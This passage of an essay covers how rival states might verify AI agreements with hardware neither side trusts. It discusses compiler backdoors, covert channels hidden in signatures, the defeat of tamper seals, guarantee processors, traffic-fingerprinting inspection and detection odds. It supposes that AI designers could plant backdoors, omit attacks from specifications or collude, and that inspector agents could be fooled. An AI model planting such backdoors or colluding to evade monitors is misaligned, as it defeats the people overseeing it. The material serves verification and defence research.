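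**Choosing constants in public** deals with rigged numbers. Suppose three states need a random digit. Each secretly picks one and publishes a fingerprint that fixes its choice without revealing it. They then reveal their digits, say 4, 9 and 8, add them to get 21, and keep the last digit, 1. If even one state picked at random and kept its choice secret, the result is random. (The states also need a rule for what happens if one of them dislikes the likely result and refuses to reveal its digit.)

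Designers more often derive constants from a familiar number such as π by a published recipe, which leaves more room for cheating. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) analysed an attacker who secretly knows that some elliptic curves are weak. They found that how hard it is to get such a curve accepted depends on what the public will tolerate. Suppose one curve in a million is weak. If the designer can choose among 100 familiar numbers, 100 ways to process them and 100 ways to format the result, that gives a million innocent-looking recipes, and the chance that at least one produces a weak curve is 63%. An AI that was better at mathematics than everyone else would be well placed to know of such a weakness.

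**Comparing independent compilers** answers Thompson's trick. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, starts with a finished compiler and the source code it supposedly came from. In the simplest case, the supplier built the compiler by having an earlier copy compile that source. The buyer then does the following:

1. Compile the source with an unrelated compiler. The result contains different instructions from the supplier's compiler, but it should behave in the same way.
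2. Use that result to compile the source again.
3. Compare this second result with the supplier's compiler. If both are honest, they match bit for bit.

To escape detection, an attacker would also have to corrupt the unrelated compiler, which the buyer can choose after the attack. A buyer who distrusts an AI could use a compiler finished before the AI existed. But a match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to find any backdoor in the source itself.

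Wheeler thinks the method could extend to hardware, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files. He cites researchers who showed that someone at a factory could sabotage a chip by adding as little as one gate. He also cites an X-ray technique that might one day image a whole chip without damaging it, so inspectors could examine the chips that go into use and not just a sample they destroy.

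**Using several designers** can make one designer's backdoor useless. If two AIs each design a layer of encryption with its own key, someone who wants to read the data has to get through both. The AIs could also review each other's work. The approach fails if the AIs cooperate or if the same company or intruder has corrupted both, and copies of one model are hardly separate designers. Using several designers also makes sabotage easier, because any one of them can disable a device that needs every layer to run.

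Some backdoors can be removed even if nobody can find them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that rely on a pattern in the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer is always a weighted sum of the inputs. A user who wants the answer for *x* can pick a random *r*, run the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, then subtract the second answer from the first. The model never receives *x*, so a trigger hidden in *x* does nothing. Few real decisions follow such a simple rule, and recognising a forbidden training run probably does not.

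### Simple enough to check

People can check a design most thoroughly when they understand every part of it. They may be able to make a design that simple without an AI, but an AI can still help when a simple idea is hard to think of. For example, the makers of some early smartcards missed the bank card fix, which subtracts a try before comparing the PIN, though it is obvious once pointed out. An AI could supply many such ideas, and people could check each one without trusting the AI.

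If protection against states needs a design too complicated for people to follow, they have to trust the proof, which requires understanding only its specification, its assumptions and the checker. For software this may be a reasonable trade-off, since a specification can be far shorter than the program, and the bank card's specification fits in two sentences. Engineers could also let the AI design complicated parts freely while a small, verified core prevents those parts from reaching the keys, much as seL4 prevented the red team from reaching the helicopter's flight controls.

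A proof helps less with a tamper-resistant casing, because judging whether the specification lists every possible attack may be as hard as judging the design itself. An AI that wrote the list could hide a way in by leaving out one attack. The proof would still be valid, and the people who checked it would be safe only if one of them thought of the missing attack.

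## How do rivals check each other with devices neither side trusts?

Arms-control negotiators have long had to rely on equipment whose designer they did not trust. A monitoring device sits on the territory of the state being monitored, called the host. The host fears that the device will collect more information than the treaty allows, and the inspectors fear that the host will tamper with it. Each side also suspects that a device built by the other contains a backdoor.

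The inspectors can't keep the design secret either. Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, point out that the host owns the building, can call on a nation's experts, and will often insist on a full account of how the monitoring works. The inspectors may have to give that account, so Kerckhoffs's advice that designers assume the enemy knows the system applies here.

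### Messages that the host can read but not forge

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories spent nearly two decades on this problem, starting with a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Seismometers at each state's test sites would detect forbidden explosions. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook, the steel tube and concrete around each seismometer made the assembly so solid that anyone who interfered with it would probably shake the seismometer, which would record the attack.

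The readings still had to reach the other state through the host's territory. If the sensor sent them unprotected, the host could replace the tremor of a bomb with readings from a quiet day. If the sensor encrypted them with a secret key, the host could not tell whether it was also sending other information, such as troop movements.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a solution with two keys. The sensor encrypts with a secret key, and the host has a matching key that can only decrypt. Every genuine message ends with an agreed pattern, such as 16 zero bits. The host decrypts each message before passing it on, to confirm that it contains only the agreed data. To forge a message, the host would need a ciphertext that decrypts to something ending in that pattern. Without the sensor's key, it can only guess, with a 1 in 65,536 chance of success each time.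 A longer pattern lowers the odds further.

A single key for both jobs would be less satisfactory. If the host had the key in advance, it could forge messages. If the inspectors handed the key over only after each message, the host would have to trust them until then.

A state could also disown an embarrassing message by claiming that the official who made the key had defected and forged the message. According to Anderson, the sensor therefore had to generate its own keys after both sides sealed it, so that no official ever knew them.

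In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons linked two or more of these channels so that each party needed to trust only the part it contributed. For example, if an American unit and a Soviet unit both sign every reading, a forger needs both keys. He called the result a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the sensor worked and considered only manipulation of its data. If the host explodes a bomb in a large cavern, the cavern muffles the tremor and the sensor signs an accurate but misleading reading.

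### A hidden message in a signature

Simmons also found a way for the device to cheat the host. Under President Carter, the United States considered moving 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000. To show that there were no more than 100 missiles, a Soviet sensor in each silo would report whether the silo held one. Each report would be a single bit, signed by the sensor and sent to Moscow through an American facility. If a sensor could secretly send ten more bits, it could identify its silo, and the Soviet Union would know which silos to target.

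A signature can carry those ten bits. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so the same message has many valid signatures. A rigged sensor can try random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature encode the silo's number, which takes about 1,024 attempts on average. The resulting signature is valid and looks like any other. In the schemes Simmons analysed, an accomplice who knows the signing secret can recover a hidden message of the same length as the open one.

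The remedy is a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message. The United States never used the missile plan, but the discovery matters for any monitoring device, because restricting a device to a one-bit answer is not enough if it can express that answer in more than one way.

### Showing only yes or no

Inspectors who want to confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead can measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets about the warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria, and shows only a green or red light.

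The barrier has to satisfy both sides. Inspectors worry that a barrier built by the host has a hidden switch that turns the light green, while the host worries that one built by the inspectors stores the measurement. Researchers at Princeton built an experimental barrier around the 6502, a processor from 1975 with only a few thousand transistors. The processor's designers are unlikely to have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection decades later.

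Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if the inspectors can choose the questions. Ten questions of the form "is there more than this much plutonium?" can narrow 1,024 possible amounts to one. The two sides therefore have to agree on the questions in advance.

Rivals can guard against some hidden functions by choosing devices at random. One side makes ten identical copies, and the other side picks one to use and takes the remaining nine apart. If the maker has rigged one copy, it has a 10% chance of going into use and a 90% chance of being taken apart. If the maker has rigged two or more, at least one will be taken apart. Anderson reports that designers proposed several schemes of this kind for the test-ban sensors.

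These odds assume that experts would recognise a rigged copy when they took it apart. They also apply only up to the moment the device is chosen. After that, it stays in the host's building, where somebody could open it.

### How seals fail

Inspectors have traditionally relied on seals to show whether anyone has opened a device. Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that spent years trying to defeat them, and he later continued this work at Argonne. An attacker defeats a seal by removing it and resealing the device, with the original seal or a counterfeit, without being detected.

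By 2006 the team had studied 244 kinds of seal, both mechanical and electronic, whose prices differed by a factor of 10,000. More than half were in use for critical applications, and 19% played a role in nuclear safeguards. One practised person with low-tech tools could defeat every one of them:

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for the fastest attack on each seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
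| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |

Expensive seals were hardly any better. Each extra dollar in price added an average of 0.3 seconds to the attack. These times somewhat understate the attacker's effort, since becoming proficient at an attack often took much longer than thinking of it. But a state that wanted to open a monitoring device would have plenty of time to practise.

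Johnston and colleagues thought most of the attacks had practical countermeasures. Users would have to change how they install and inspect seals, and inspectors would need hands-on training in the weaknesses of the particular seal they were checking. Most security programmes, including those for nuclear safeguards, were unwilling to spend the time and money.

Johnston and colleagues also proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which starts with a secret number, typically one or two bytes long, and erases it when it detects tampering. Inspectors check that the number is still there. An ordinary seal records that someone has opened it, so an attacker can erase the record or fit a fresh seal. An attacker who fits a counterfeit anti-evidence seal has to guess the number, with a 1 in 256 chance for one byte or 1 in 65,536 for two. The seal still has to detect the intrusion, and Johnston and colleagues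 did not expect it to give an absolute guarantee.

They therefore looked for a way to protect the readings even if a break-in went unnoticed. Their cipher gives every digit of a reading its own random table, which replaces each of the ten digits with another, or occasionally with itself. The device erases each table after using it once. A one-time pad alone would not protect the readings, because the host knows the true reading and could alter the encrypted version to give a different one, just as an enemy who knows that an encrypted message means WAIT can change it to mean MOVE.

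Suppose the device recorded a 6 and wrote it down as an 8. A host who breaks in later learns that 8 stood for 6 in that table, but nothing about the other nine entries. To change the reading to 2, the host has to guess which of the nine remaining digits stood for 2. The chance of changing ten digits as intended is 1 in 9¹⁰, or about 1 in 3.5 billion, and a cleverer attacker would do no better. This protects readings made before the break-in, as long as the tables were random and the device erased them. Later readings are less secure, because the device has to detect the intruder and erase a secret in time.

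Sandia National Laboratories (2019) described a newer protocol for cameras, door switches and other sensors that combines several of these ideas. Each sensor signs its data at the source and numbers its messages so that inspectors can spot missing or repeated ones. The sensor sits in an enclosure that destroys the signing key if it detects tampering. The enclosure remains the weak point, because an intruder who takes the key undetected can sign false data as if it came from the sensor.

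### A guarantee processor or a shared data centre

Inspectors would have far more to check under an AI agreement than when they monitor seismic tremors or missile silos. An AI chip performs an enormous number of calculations, most of them commercially or militarily sensitive, and inspectors would want to know whether any were part of a forbidden training run.

In the flexHEG design, a second chip called the guarantee processor sits beside the AI chip in a protected enclosure. It monitors the instructions and data going in and out of the AI chip, counts operations, and can produce signed records of how much computing or which data a training run used. It can also support a claim that the AI chip did not do something, by accounting for all of that chip's work. If sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure wipes its secrets and may blow fuses that permanently disable the chip.

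*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the guarantee processor with other ways to build monitoring into chips. Designers can concentrate their defences on one enclosure, whereas Petrie's off-switches are exposed all over the chip. But the guarantee processor is a single point of failure. It also sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and nobody has published how much this would slow the chip. When Ansari wrote, nobody had manufactured either design or tested it against physical attack.

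The flexHEG proposal expresses confidence that some version is feasible, but accepts that early versions may have to compromise on security. It also calls for publishing the design, which would let a rival inspect the design but not verify that a given chip matches it.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The shared centre would run computations that check compliance without exposing the secrets involved. This would confine some of the difficulty to one building, which two states could watch much more closely than every chip in both countries.

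Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training over many small data centres and that treaties may have to cover secret military work. They still concluded that states, though unable to verify rules on data-centre computing today, could do so within a few years if they made a serious effort. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Their scheme still requires the shared centre to contain hardware that both rivals can trust, which has been hard to achieve even for simpler devices.

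### Watching the boundary

Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* recounts that arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and failed. It quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". In one demonstration, researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, without adding gates or altering the layout. Even an electron microscope would hardly reveal the change, so taking apart randomly chosen copies gives little protection against such sabotage.

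His alternative, which has acquired the name "Glass Perimeter", does not require mutually trusted chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would tap every information-carrying wire between an AI data centre and the outside world. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sets out how the rest of the system might work:

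1. Fibre splitters copy the traffic entering and leaving the monitored machines.
2. The inspectors' device calculates a fingerprint of each slice of traffic and sends out only the fingerprints. The host calculates them too, and checks that nothing else leaves.
3. The host stores the traffic, along with a list of what each slice contains.
4. Later, the inspectors pick fingerprints at random. The host has to deliver the matching traffic to a sealed room inside the data centre.
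5. In that room, each side uses its own computer to repeat the AI's work and check it against the rules. A verdict leaves only if both computers agree.

The only parts both sides have to trust are simple ones such as the splitters. The simplest splitters are glass fibres fused together. They have no electronics that could hide a program, and either side can examine them under a microscope. Each side trusts its own processors, as in Simmons's chain of channels.

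The host still has to guard against hidden messages, because an inspectors' device might encode secrets in the exact timing of its signals or in slight changes to the light. The host therefore converts each signal from light to electricity and back, then chooses when to send it on. The device adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry information. If it signs the fingerprints, it needs a scheme with only one valid signature per message. Otherwise it could hide a message in its choice of signature, which is the channel Simmons described. The device can also leak one bit by malfunctioning on purpose, so the two sides have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

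Random sampling makes the work manageable, as it does when inspectors take chips apart. If 300 random checks find nothing, the inspectors can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the traffic is illicit. After 10,000 clean checks, they can be equally confident that the share is below 0.03%. In a large data centre, these figures hardly depend on the total amount of traffic. But 0.03% of a very large amount may still matter, and the calculation assumes that the computers in the sealed room detect every violation in the traffic they check.

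The system also cannot check a data centre that the inspectors do not know exists, so a treaty would need a separate way to track chips. Checking training may be harder than checking the answers of a finished model, because the inspectors might have to repeat a long stretch of work on the whole data centre. Cankaya wants a system that states can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the hardware. The proposal is still a working draft, with many questions for outside experts.

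He also concedes much of the maxim, since he thinks engineers are unlikely to achieve full assurance against tampering by a highly capable opponent in the near future, if ever. His design therefore relies on guards, cameras and inspections, with seals as only one layer of defence, so that no device has to withstand years of unsupervised access by the host.

### Evidence instead of a perfect barrier

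Ansari argues that this is the right standard for AI agreements in general. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, does not make such diversion physically impossible. It aims to find out. Protection for AI chips would likewise have to leave evidence of tampering, and how much more it must do depends on the attacker:

| Attacker | Likely methods | What the protection has to achieve |
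|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding fees or reporting rules | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in licence checks | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| Well-resourced groups that are not states | Side channels, voltage glitches, some physical attacks | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| States with specialist chip laboratories | Circuit editing, probing, sabotage in the factory | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

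Ansari thinks that even a state could not edit thousands of chips one by one, and that sabotage in the factory is the greater danger because it can affect a whole production run. He is right about attacks that must be repeated on every chip, but some physical attacks need to succeed only once. In the TEE.fail attack, a key from one set of machines let researchers sign false attestations for any computer. A design meets Ansari's standard against states only if the secrets from one chip are useless on other chips.

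Johnston's results are a further warning, because the seals he defeated were tamper-evident. Revealing an attack is easier than preventing one, but a cheap seal checked by an untrained inspector may not do even that. Ansari also lists methods that a counterfeit seal would not defeat. Inspectors could cut open sample chips to study their circuits, or look for chips that do not match the official register.

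The timetable is tight. Ansari allows 18 months to four years for development, as the 2023 handbook did for tamper resistance, and another four years for the new chips to spread widely. He wrote in April 2026, so on his estimates the chips would be in wide use between late 2031 and early 2034. Governments can impose a design most easily while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and he thinks this period could end as early as 2032 or last until about 2036. Inspectors can already visit data centres, but the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed.

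### How many inspections are enough?

The maxim matters less if the protection only has to make cheating difficult and likely to be discovered. A host that smashes a monitor gives inspectors evidence of tampering, and one that fakes the monitor's reports still has to get past every inspection.

Suppose each inspection has only a 10% chance of detecting a violation. The chance that a cheat survives *n* independent inspections is 0.9ⁿ:

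| Inspections | Chance of detecting the cheat at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 22 | 90% |
| 44 | 99% |

The host will therefore probably get caught even if it has a 90% chance of beating any single inspection. Cankaya draws on work by the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell on opponents who cheat only if they expect to avoid detection. The risk of detection deters such an opponent when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the cost of being caught, exceeds the gain. If cheating would bring a state $10 billion, a 10% chance of detection deters it only if being caught costs more than $100 billion. With a 90% chance, a cost of just over $11 billion is enough.

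The inspections also have to happen in time. At one a month, 22 inspections take almost two years. A forbidden three-month training run would undergo only three inspections, which together have a 27% chance of detecting it. And if a state believed that the finished AI would protect it from any punishment, even a high chance of detection might not deter it.

**The weakest assumption is that inspections are independent.** Suppose there is a 50% chance that the host has found a trick the inspectors' method can never detect. If it hasn't, each inspection has a 20% chance of success. A single inspection still has a 10% chance overall, but 22 inspections now reach only about 50%, and a thousand would do no better. Repeating the same check on the same counterfeit seal adds very little, so inspectors need to vary their methods as well as their visits.

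If five people check independently and each has a 10% chance of missing a mistake, all five should miss it only once in 100,000 times. Anderson gives an example where the checks were not independent. In 2007, US Air Force crews loaded six live nuclear warheads onto an aircraft by mistake and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Procedures required several separate checks before take-off, but some people skipped theirs, one checked the wrong wing, and the storage schedule was out of date. Nobody noticed the warheads for 36 hours. Anderson attributes this to people relaxing when they expect others to check.

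More inspections also produce more false alarms. If each has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, an honest host has a 20% chance of being accused at least once in 22 inspections. A computer that repeats an AI's work may get a different answer because of a software error or a cosmic ray. The agreement will soon collapse if the parties treat every mismatch as cheating, but they can't excuse every mismatch as a fault, because a cheat could then use the same excuse. Cankaya therefore wants them to measure ordinary error rates before they start, and to agree on how they will investigate a mismatch and reach a conclusion.

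### What AI could do for the inspectors

Cankaya expects AI "inspector agents" in the sealed room to help with the inspecting. His system would screen millions of workloads a day, and judging whether an AI's answer served a forbidden purpose is too complicated for a simple rule. A host might fool an agent, or the agent's makers might have given it a backdoor, so each side would run its own and compare verdicts. Cankaya also assumes that the opposing states have AI to help them attack.

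He wants the devices that handle secrets to be simple enough for people to verify, with fixed circuits or formally verified logic. AI could help write the proofs, but his plan does not depend on that or on a superior AI to design the equipment. Harack and colleagues likewise think that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology.

Ansari mentions a proposal for future AI systems to run evaluations, write compliance reports and detect safety incidents, but does not consider using AI to design tamper protection. He distinguishes three kinds of attacker by their money and equipment, but not by the AI they can use. This omission is significant because a company with a capable AI might find firmware flaws that he would expect only a state to find.

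Better AI could also help the inspectors after the event, because they can re-examine stored traffic with each new generation of AI. A host who cheats today therefore has to deceive software that does not exist yet. With a sealed device, the advantage goes to the owner, who can use each new generation to attack an old design. Re-examination works only while the host must keep the records and nobody can break the fingerprints. If a mathematical discovery let the host prepare an innocent file with the same fingerprint as a guilty one, the host could hand over the innocent file and pass the check.
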